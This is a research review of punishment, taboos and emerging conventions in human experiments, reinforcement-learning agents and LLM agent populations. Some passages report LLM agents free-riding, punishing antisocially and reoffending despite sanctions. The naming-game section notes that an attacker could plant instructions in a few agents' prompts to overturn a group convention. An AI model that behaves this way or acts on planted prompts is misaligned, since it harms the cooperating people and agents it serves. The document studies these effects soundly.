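Antisocial punishment was stronger in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal enforcement works better alongside courts and police, rather than mainly as a substitute for them. But countries with a strong rule of law also differ from the rest in many other ways, and students in one city may not represent a country. Bortolotti and colleagues found that even two groups from a single area can differ considerably.

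Punishment may also work partly through shame. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people in some cities may have felt less ashamed when others punished them for giving too little. They cite an experiment by Masclet, Noussair, Tucker and Villeval (2003) as evidence that low contributors can respond to disapproval even when it carries no fine. Such informal enforcement leaves payoffs unchanged, so it can only work on people who care what others think of them. Where it does work, it has the advantage of destroying no money.

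### Language models choose whether to have sanctions

Even if a language model feels no shame, an experiment can penalize it by deducting points. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players choose whether to join a group that allows sanctions.

Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds:

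1. Each agent joins either the group with sanctions or the group without them.
2. It gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides them equally among that group's members.
3. Each agent gets another 20 tokens. In the group with sanctions, it can spend these on the other members. One token either adds 1 to another agent's earnings or removes 3.

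An agent earns 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. When all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes. It therefore gains 15.4 tokens by free-riding, and the others have to spend 6 tokens on punishing it to make free-riding a loss. Agents cannot talk to one another, and the program gives them new labels each round so that they cannot track individuals.

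The experiment compared four conventional models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. One reasoning model, o3-mini, ran at three levels of reasoning effort. In the table, a free-riding choice is a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free-riding choices | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
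|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
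| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four are the conventional models. Each figure is an average of five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which had one run each because they were expensive.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. All the conventional models became more cooperative or stayed highly cooperative. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed as its agents left the group that allowed sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened. The two models that were run only once swung between cooperation and defection.

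Llama's average contribution was close to the human players' 18.3 tokens, but its agents gave more rewards than punishments, as did those of every other model. People used 1.66 punishments for every reward. A punishment destroys 4 tokens, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so agents that all reward one another equally end up with as many tokens as they had before.

This makes contributions a poor guide to how well the groups did. GPT-4o's agents contributed 5 tokens fewer than Llama's but earned more, because they almost never punished. At high effort, o3-mini's agents contributed nearly as much as GPT-4o's. Without punishment they would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but they earned 37, less than if they had all contributed nothing and punished no one.

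### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models to make choices that are rational for the individual but bad for the group. Some of the agents' written explanations support this. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that others usually gave about 10 tokens and that nothing could make them give more, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. A Llama agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong, because each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor unless the agent is alone in its group. The Llama agent also gave earning rewards and influencing others as reasons to contribute, which is a better argument. Still, a model that calculates more carefully might well contribute less.

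The comparison between models cannot show that reasoning caused the difference in behavior. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and they differ from the conventional models in size and training as well as in how long they reason. The conventional models also wrote out a justification for each choice, so they did some reasoning too.

The three versions of o3-mini offer a better comparison because they differ only in their effort setting. As effort increased, contributions rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, while free-riding choices went from 7 per cent to none and then to 30 per cent. The evidence is weak because there was only one run at high effort, but it gives little support to the idea that more reasoning steadily makes a model less cooperative.

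When choosing a group, the most cooperative models and o1-mini both mentioned maximising their payoff about 94 per cent of the time, so their stated reasons do not divide neatly into selfish and generous. They differed in how they thought they could maximise it. The cooperative models gave fostering cooperation as a reason in 83 per cent of these choices, against 29 per cent for o1-mini, which was much more likely to say that it wanted to avoid risk or complexity. Often, o1-mini avoided the group that could have restrained free-riding, then gave the lack of enforcement as a reason to free-ride. Its agents earned an average of 39.8 tokens, slightly less than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o categorised the models' explanations, which may not be what produced their choices.

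Further runs suggest that sanctions had little to do with Llama's cooperation. When the researchers cut the effect of a punishment from 3 tokens to 1, Llama still contributed 94 per cent of its tokens. It did the same when they changed the multiplier. These agents seem inclined to contribute under almost any rules. If so, the option to punish mostly gave them a way to lose tokens. GPT-4o mini seems to have had a similar inclination, since it never free-rode even though it spent about two-fifths of its time in the group without sanctions.

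o1-mini's responses are harder to explain. Raising the multiplier to 2.5 made contributing cheaper, but the model's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. When the prompt called the game a "community project initiative" and the group with sanctions "the Accountable Group", free-riding fell from 69 to 46 per cent of choices, although o1-mini joined that group no more often than before. Each variation had only one run, so either change could be partly chance.

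### What newer experiments add

The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* date from 2024 and early 2025. Affonso found that cooperation rose over the generations in some model families and fell in others, so greater ability does not consistently bring less cooperation in more recent models. A direct test of the reasoning explanation would run the same recent model many times with reasoning on and off, in games with and without sanctions.

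Newer evidence on punishment itself is more consistent. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven models matched people's first-round contributions to a public good. The models' contributions did not then decline as people's did. Adding costly punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

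The lack of a decline may be part of the explanation. Agents that keep contributing without punishment have less to gain from it than Fehr and Gächter's players, whose contributions fell towards zero without it. But this can't explain why punishment made things worse. Contributions collapsed furthest in the models that punished most, and the study concludes that agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. The collapse could also be partly a cause of the punishment, since agents have more to punish when contributions are falling. The comparison between games with and without punishment is stronger evidence, because the experimenters controlled whether agents could punish.

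In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, misdirected punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size, and it was apparently not revenge. The amount of punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with how much it gave in the next (−0.13 to +0.12). In the models with the most antisocial punishment, it appeared in the first round, before there was anything to avenge. If this result holds up, hiding who punished whom would not help these agents the way it might help people. The study treats the result as provisional and calls for a replication, partly because a program had to convert the agents' free-text answers into numbers.

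Agents may also be unlikely to think of peer punishment themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) let groups of LLM agents discuss and propose their own rules, ten times in each of three environments. The agents could have adopted a rule telling members to spend 1 token to take 3 from another member, the same ratio Herrmann and colleagues used. None of the 30 groups proposed such a rule, although an evolutionary search for good rules produced one. The groups often proposed penalties, but always left the simulation or an overseer to impose them.

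## Learning agents, poisonous berries and a pointless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied reinforcement-learning agents that had to learn by trial and error what punishment was and how to use it, which Fehr and Gächter's students already knew. The agents learned to follow a useful rule sooner when their group also had a pointless one.

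### A world with one bad berry

Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries of 24 colours. Each berry earns 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous. The poison takes effect 100 time steps after an agent eats one, and from then on the agent gets only 1 point per berry.

Each agent is a neural network that sees only the coloured pixels around it and starts by moving at random. An agent eats many other berries before the poison takes effect, so it has difficulty learning which one caused the loss. Researchers call this a credit-assignment problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), gives a human example. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents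 pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. The cooks generally cannot explain the practice except as tradition.

A taboo can solve this problem because punishment arrives sooner than the poison does. Any agent can fire a beam at a neighbour. If a berry is taboo, an agent that eats it changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see its own mark. The payoffs from firing depend on that mark:

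| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | 35 | −55 |
| Marked agent | +15 | 35 | −20 |

An agent that fires regardless of colour gains on average only if more than 57 per cent of its targets are marked (20/35), so it has to learn to tell marked targets from unmarked ones. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points but risks losing 35, so it loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above about 11 per cent.

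### What the taboos changed

Köster and colleagues trained separate populations under three sets of rules:

| Taboo berries | Time spent poisoned | Group's total points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not fall | Lowest once initial learning was over |
| The poisonous one | Fell | Higher |
| The poisonous one and a harmless one | Fell further | Highest in the middle of training |

The totals include the reward lost to punishment, so the useful taboo was worth enforcing. The last row is surprising. Early in training, populations with two taboos ate more forbidden berries than populations with one, as expected with twice as many kinds to avoid. Later they ate fewer, even counting both kinds together.

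The researchers divided training into ten periods. The groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

### Why a pointless rule can help

The agents learn in a particular order:

1. They stop firing at unmarked agents, because this loses points.
2. They learn that firing at marked agents earns points. They can discover this only by meeting marked agents, and a second taboo produces more of them.
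3. Once punishment is quick and likely, eating a forbidden berry is soon followed by a large loss. Agents then learn to avoid those berries, including the poisonous one.

Enforcing either taboo takes the same skills of spotting the mark, getting within range and aiming, so practice at enforcing one carries over to the other. Agents must still learn to comply with each taboo separately, since learning to avoid the harmless berry doesn't teach them about the pink one.

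To check what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues took copies of them from different points in training and put each in an empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with one taboo, those whose agents punished more readily early in training were much less drawn to the poisonous berry later (a correlation of −0.86). Among populations with two, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance, perhaps because all of them punished readily and there was little variation to explain.

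The researchers controlled which taboos each population had, so the comparison is good evidence that the extra taboo caused the improvement. It is less clear that the rule had to be pointless, since any second rule that agents often broke might have given them the same practice. A later draft, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), addresses this objection by arguing that useful rules are hard to add, because someone first has to work out what causes harm, while a group can invent silly ones whenever it needs them.

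The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of Axelrod's problem. His punishers lost points and died out, while an agent here earns 15 points for each correct punishment and so has no incentive to leave punishing to others. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed both this reward and the taboos from outside. Their result concerns how fast agents learn to enforce a rule when they are already rewarded for enforcing it.

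### When the extra taboo costs more than it gains

The group loses 20 points with each correct punishment, and a poisoned agent loses 3 points on each berry it eats later. A punishment therefore has to prevent the loss from poison on about seven berries to make up for the 20 points. Punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry prevents no poisoning directly, so the group makes up those points only if the practice makes its agents better at enforcing the taboo on poisonous berries.

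Agents with the extra taboo kept avoiding poison better, but the 2021 draft reports that their groups were better off only in the middle of training. It suggests that this was because enforcing a useless rule was a continuing burden, and that agents may have avoided poison partly by moving more slowly. It calls such burdens "a strong counterweight" to the usefulness of silly rules in the real world.

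Dropping the pointless taboo once the agents are trained may be risky. The 2020 version reports that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing unmarked agents, at 55 points a time, while populations with both taboos did not. None of these experiments tested removing a taboo partway through.

The 2020 version also varied the setting. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but the pattern was uneven. The benefit peaked at eight agents, the number in the main experiment.

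### Pointless rules as evidence about a group

A pointless rule might also help agents that already know how to punish. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that such rules show members whether their group still enforces its rules at all. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it does not. (By this definition even the taboo on poisonous berries would be silly, since only the eater suffers. Köster and colleagues use the words more loosely.)

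One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They smoke the feathers as well as the shafts, and use only dark feathers. The one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers is mocked and does not socialise with the rest of the village. The Awá do not see these rules as silly, because the rules express their beliefs about masculinity and the spirit world.

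In the model, members of a group meet in pairs. One is the potential victim of a rule-breaker and the other is a bystander, who either always punishes or never does. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing. Punishers lose a small amount in every meeting by signalling that they are punishers, and any member can leave for good and get 0 from then on. Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers, and the signalling loss raises that threshold slightly.

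A member has to estimate the share of punishers in the group from experience. Suppose a long-standing member's belief rests on the equivalent of having met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, while an uncertain member's rests on 1.2 and 0.8. Both put the share at 60 per cent. If each then meets one non-punisher, the long-standing member revises the estimate to 59 per cent (30/51), while the uncertain member revises it to 40 per cent (1.2/3) and may leave a good group as a result.

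Silly rules reduce this risk by adding meetings in which the member learns about a bystander without putting much at stake. If nine in ten meetings concern silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for every important meeting instead of one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents in each of three situations:

- **60 per cent are punishers and members are fairly sure of it.** Silly rules only add costs, and groups with more of them shrink and collapse more often.
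- **60 per cent are punishers but members are unsure.** When signalling is cheap, silly rules help. About three-quarters of groups in which 90 per cent of meetings were silly still existed after 250 important meetings per member, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.
- **Only 40 per cent are punishers and members are unsure.** Groups with many silly rules collapse sooner. This is good for the members, who lose by staying.

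Whether a punisher does better to stay in a group with silly rules depends on how many points each signal loses them. With 60 per cent punishers, a victim gains 0.2 points on average from an important meeting. Each member is the victim half the time, so an important meeting is worth 0.1 points on average. If a punisher loses 0.02 points per signal, they still gain 0.08 per meeting in a group without silly rules. But if nine meetings in ten are silly, they signal ten times for each important meeting, lose 0.2 points, and do better to leave. If each signal loses them only 0.0005 points, ten signals add up to 0.005, and they do better to stay.

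The argument assumes that a person who punishes breaches of silly rules will punish serious ones too. A group that polices clothing eagerly but ignores theft would mislead newcomers. The berry experiment builds in a similar link, because breaking either taboo leaves the same mark on an agent and punishing either breach earns the same reward. If the link holds, artificial agents that ignore a group's silly rules could do harm without breaking any important one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility that many self-driving cars of this kind would leave human drivers with less evidence about whether anyone enforces the rules of the road.

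### Learning the rule from public sanctions

Both models fix the rules in advance. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that have to learn for themselves what their group disapproves of. Nothing is forbidden until the agents start to punish it.

Whenever one agent has another within range of its punishing beam, it either fires, which counts as disapproval, or does not, which counts as approval. Every agent can see a public record of these choices and of what the agent making each choice saw just before. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a group member would fire. Training penalises the classifier by

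−log(probability it gave to what actually happened).

If it gives firing a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 when the agent fired and 2.30 when it did not. Over many examples, these penalties push the estimates towards the group's actual behaviour.

The classifier then changes the agent's reward. An agent that fires gets a bonus if its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at one half or more. Otherwise it gets a penalty, which is twice as large as the bonus in the main experiments. An agent that doesn't fire gets neither. This directly rewards the agent for punishing as the group does, but it learns to comply only because other agents punish it. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

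Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two social dilemmas. In one, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so the group does best by agreeing on one colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. In the other, apples grow faster the more unequal two kinds of pollution are, so agents need to agree on which kind to clean up. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it last did, and grey agents are usually free-riding.

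Groups with the classifier earned more in both games than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. In the berry game, the leading colour took up more than half of the patches on average. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other game, so the gain must have come from firing at different targets rather than firing less often.

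Each group's norm grew out of chance patterns in early play, which the classifier learned and the bonus then reinforced. Some groups settled on blue berries, even though no agent preferred them. This is a small example of the earlier point that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Because different groups settled on different colours, these agents also come closer than Köster and colleagues' agents to passing Anagnou and Salge's third test for a norm.

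Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers early, because when the classifiers kept learning, the agents' earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but one possibility is that agents gave up the punished behaviour, so the classifiers saw no more examples of it and stopped classifying it as forbidden. In Axelrod's norms game, too, a norm that nobody broke could decay unnoticed. The agents also did less well, though still better than ordinary ones, when each could learn only from the sanctions it had seen itself.

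Agents can also learn a group's rules without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer rules by watching experienced members and pass them on as the population changes. But these agents are designed to obey whatever rules they infer, and the paper leaves open why a self-interested agent would.

### Agents that already know human norms

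An LLM agent can write a reprimand or call a penalty function at the first attempt, and it has already learned about poison from its training text, so it needs much less of the practice that helped Köster's agents. It can still punish the wrong target, as the previous section showed. Because its weights usually stay fixed while it works, practice can help only through what remains in its prompt or memory.

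The argument about evidence should carry over better. A model cannot learn by reading which rules the group it is dealing with enforces today. But silly rules help only if agents learn from what happens to others, and recent experiments suggest that they often do not. *NormGym* finds that current LLM agents learn unfamiliar norms only from their own violations, not from other agents' violations or compliance. Training them to predict what is permissible for themselves and for others helped somewhat.

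*Reading the Room* tested newcomers on 48 arbitrary rules, such as including a musical note in every message or replacing "and" with "drendal". The newcomer, a small model, had to answer difficult exam questions. Two established agents shared their reasoning if its message followed the rule, and otherwise replied only "No response." Following the rule therefore improved the newcomer's answers, but the newcomer could not learn a rule from a memory of the last ten debates, even with help from a frontier model.

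Newcomers' messages followed the group's rule much more often when a second model edited them to fit it. They did so 69 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B as the editor, but only about 35 per cent with either of two other models. Some of these failures are weak evidence about norm learning. Rules that required using a word an exact number of times had a success rate of only 17 per cent, and a model may infer such a rule correctly and then miscount.

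In a second experiment, the established agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers copied these along with the rule. With the editing methods that focused most on sanctions, the newcomers copied fewer habits, which is some support for the approach of Vinitsky and colleagues, but they still copied many. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents habits such as opening with a sonnet, so that copying left less room for anything else. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but the models went on copying, ran short of space, and did worse at both answering the questions and following the rule. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both scores fell by more than half.

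Pointless behaviour therefore seems more likely to confuse an LLM newcomer than to inform it, at least when only some of it is enforced. None of these studies repeats Köster and colleagues' test of whether adding an enforced but pointless rule makes agents better at following a useful one.

Even an agent that understands a sanction may not change its behaviour. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which most of the LLM agents that received a sanction offended again. One of them, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. At most three other agents were sanctioned, so this is mainly evidence about Anchor. The paper's more general explanation is that an LLM agent acts on its prompt, so a sanction that leaves the prompt unchanged may leave the behaviour unchanged too. When an agent in the berry world loses 35 points, training adjusts its network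 to make the same mistake less likely, whereas Anchor could read its sanctions but they led to no comparable adjustment.

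## LLM populations that settle on their own names and giving rules

Unlike Anchor, LLM agents in simpler settings adapt to one another when each prompt includes a record of the agent's recent results. Researchers have used such records to test whether a population can settle on a shared rule that nobody gave it.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used a naming game, in which agents try to choose the same name as their partner. A population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and the names were ten letters of the alphabet. The program repeated four steps:

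1. It picked two agents at random.
2. Each agent chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Its prompt listed the letters in random order, along with both players' choices and the payoffs from its last five games.
3. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
4. The program added the game to both agents' memories and dropped any game more than five back.

This is a coordination game, so a shared letter is a convention. If the partner chooses the same letter with probability *q*, an agent's expected payoff is 150*q* − 50. An agent loses an average of 35 points a game when everyone picks at random from ten letters (*q* = 1/10), and gains 100 when everyone uses the same letter. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a population, so agents had no reason to aim for agreement across the group.

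Populations of all four models agreed on a shared letter. Those of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by the fifteenth population round, while Llama 2 70B took longer. (If a population round has as many pairings as there are agents, as in a later study by the same group, each agent had played about 30 games by then.) Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. With the full alphabet, they settled on A, which individual agents already strongly preferred.

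### A preference that no single agent has

In games with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on each of the four models chose M between 48.7 and 50.8 per cent of the time on their first move, when they had nothing in memory. This is consistent with having no preference. Yet Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B populations each settled on M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 populations did so in 36. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. Claude's populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which is weaker evidence, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

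The bias comes from how agents respond to their memories. After one game, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that had not, whichever letter it was. After two games, it no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, but one that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, agents chose M for 56 per cent of third moves. Agents then met M more often, which made M more likely to match, so its small advantage grew.

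*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up led by the same researcher, tested eleven pairs of words that are more sensitive than letters. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five games can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers extracted each model's word probabilities for every possible memory, which let them simulate very large populations without running the model at every step.

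Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". The word a population favoured also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two on "his", although single agents had nearly identical tendencies. Testing one agent for bias is therefore a poor way to predict what a group will do.

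Larger populations were more predictable. As GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 72, 98 and then 100. A few lucky early matches can spread either word in a small group, but such luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

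Most of these models are old, but a newer study also found that social influence does not weaken in larger groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini and two open models in groups of 20 to 500, and agents' tendency to move towards the majority opinion stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size.

### How many agents can overturn a convention?

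Ashery and colleagues also tested how well an established convention resists a committed minority, a small set of agents that never change their behaviour. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with one letter and added committed agents that always chose the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the population, based on the raw counts in the paper's 2024 preprint.

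| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The letter that populations tended to settle on was also the harder one to overturn, except in Claude's case. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 populations needed 16 committed agents out of 24, a majority, to overturn M. Ashery and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit tipping points by planting instructions in some agents' prompts. In a population like Llama 3's, one such agent might be enough, though that result rests on only three runs.

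*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the human comparison. The study put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30, where randomly matched pairs earned money if they gave the same name to a pictured face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. Minorities of up to 21 per cent failed to change the convention, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 to 31 per cent succeeded, converting between 72 and 100 per cent of the others. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

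The tipping point can be well below half because people judge by a small sample of encounters. Centola and colleagues model each person as choosing the name that would have earned the most in their recent games. When payoffs are equal, this is the name they met most often. Suppose a quarter of the group is committed to a new name and everyone else still uses the old one. A person who remembers twelve games has about a 1.4 per cent chance of having met the new name in more than half of them. Each person who switches makes it more likely that others will. With a memory of five games, the chance rises to about 10 per cent, so a smaller committed minority should be enough to tip the group.

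Claude's threshold of 21 per cent is less humanlike than it looks, because the two studies differed in ways that could have produced similar numbers by coincidence. Claude's agents remembered five games, while the human participants behaved as if they remembered between 9 and 13, which should make Claude's conventions easier to overturn. The LLM study also set a stricter standard for success, which should have the opposite effect. It required 95 per cent of recent games to end in a match, while Centola and colleagues required only that more than half of the ordinary members switch. The results for the other three models show no sign of a common threshold near 25 per cent.

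### Giving to strangers

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies a donor game, in which, unlike in the naming game, helping another agent means giving up some of one's own resources. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. In each pair, a donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice.

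Agents end with 10 units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything. In the second case, the first round raises the group's total from 120 units to 180, and each of the other eleven rounds doubles it. But each gift leaves the donor with fewer units, and the recipient never gets a chance to return the favour. A donor can gain from giving only if later donors reward it, which is called indirect reciprocity.

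Donors can do this because they see part of the recipient's record. The prompt shows what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the agent that received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The longer chain lets donors excuse an agent that refused to help a miser. If they saw only the refusal, they could not tell it from miserliness, and the agent would get a bad reputation for enforcing the rule.

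Before playing, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six agents with the most resources survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. This continues for ten generations. The model does not change, so only the written strategies evolve.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models from 2024. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose over the generations. With GPT-4o they fell in all five runs, though only slightly, because agents had given little to begin with. Several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then collapsed.

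### Why the models went different ways

Strategies from one randomly chosen agent per model give some idea of what happened. By the tenth generation, a Claude agent started by giving 62 per cent of its resources. It then gave a weighted average of the donations it could see plus 19 percentage points, up to a limit of 89 per cent. It gave less to agents that had been stingy. If every agent used this rule, donations would climb to the limit within a few rounds, because each donor gives more than the last.

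A GPT-4o agent in the tenth generation started by donating 6 per cent. It gave 7 points more if any donor in the chain had given over half, and 4 points less if any had given under a quarter, but always kept its donation between 6 and 42 per cent. If everyone used this rule, nobody would give over half, so no donation would ever rise above 6 per cent.

Claude's agents were more generous from the start, which is one of three explanations Vallinder and Hughes consider for its success. Another is that the agents may have been better at withholding donations from free-riders, which would have made generous agents more likely to survive. In six generations of the best Claude run, survivors had given more than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak.

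The remaining explanation, which involves no enforcement, is that Claude may have tended to make any strategy kinder when rewriting it. In that case, giving would have risen even if survival had nothing to do with success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that the donor-game experiment cannot rule out this explanation, and adds a comparison without selection to its own market experiment. Running the donor game with survivors picked at random would help in the same way. If giving rose just as quickly, the agents would not have needed a norm to become generous.

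Even with Claude, giving rose substantially in only three of the five runs. In those runs, agents gave an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the first generation, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a certain level of initial generosity. That fits with other cooperation games, where behaviour depends on expectations, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the three most generous runs were also the three successful ones.

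Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern. When donors saw only the last donation, giving rose less with Claude and no longer rose with Gemini. This is the best evidence that agents were responding to one another's reputations, although a longer record may also have increased giving by showing donors how much the group usually gave.

### An option to punish that Claude hardly used

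In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending some of its own resources to remove twice as much from the recipient. Average resources rose further with Claude, fell substantially with Gemini and barely changed with GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent.

Claude's agents punished so rarely that punishment itself can hardly explain the improvement. The five runs each had ten generations, with two games per generation to even out the advantage of receiving last. That makes 7,200 encounters, in which Claude's agents punished about four times. The threat of punishment might have been enough, since the prompt reminded agents that others could punish them too. People in Fehr and Gächter's experiment also contributed more as soon as punishment became possible. But Claude's results varied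 so much between runs that chance may explain some or all of the improvement. Gemini's losses are easier to explain, because each punishment destroys three units for every unit the punisher spends.

### What newer models might do

All three models are several generations old, and researchers do not seem to have repeated this exact game with current ones. The ranking of the companies' models probably no longer holds, since Affonso found that newer models can be much more or much less cooperative than their predecessors.

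The closest newer evidence is less encouraging about selection, because it shows that copying the most successful agents does not generally make a population more cooperative. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini play three social dilemmas, and assumed that users copy whichever strategies earn their peers the most. Selfish strategies came to dominate large groups, which earned little in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. None of the three was a donor game, so reputation may have had less chance to encourage cooperation.

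*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raises a different problem with the donor game. The game has a fixed last round, when donors gain nothing from a good reputation. Giving is therefore pointless in that round, which makes it pointless in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not work backwards in this way. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also objects that the program gives every donor an accurate record of the recipient's behaviour. In a less centralised system, agents would have to get this information from one another, and might lie.

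### Are the models repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the naming game does not show conventions emerging, because the models may be recalling published studies of such games (data leakage). An observer could not distinguish this recall from agents working out a convention for themselves.

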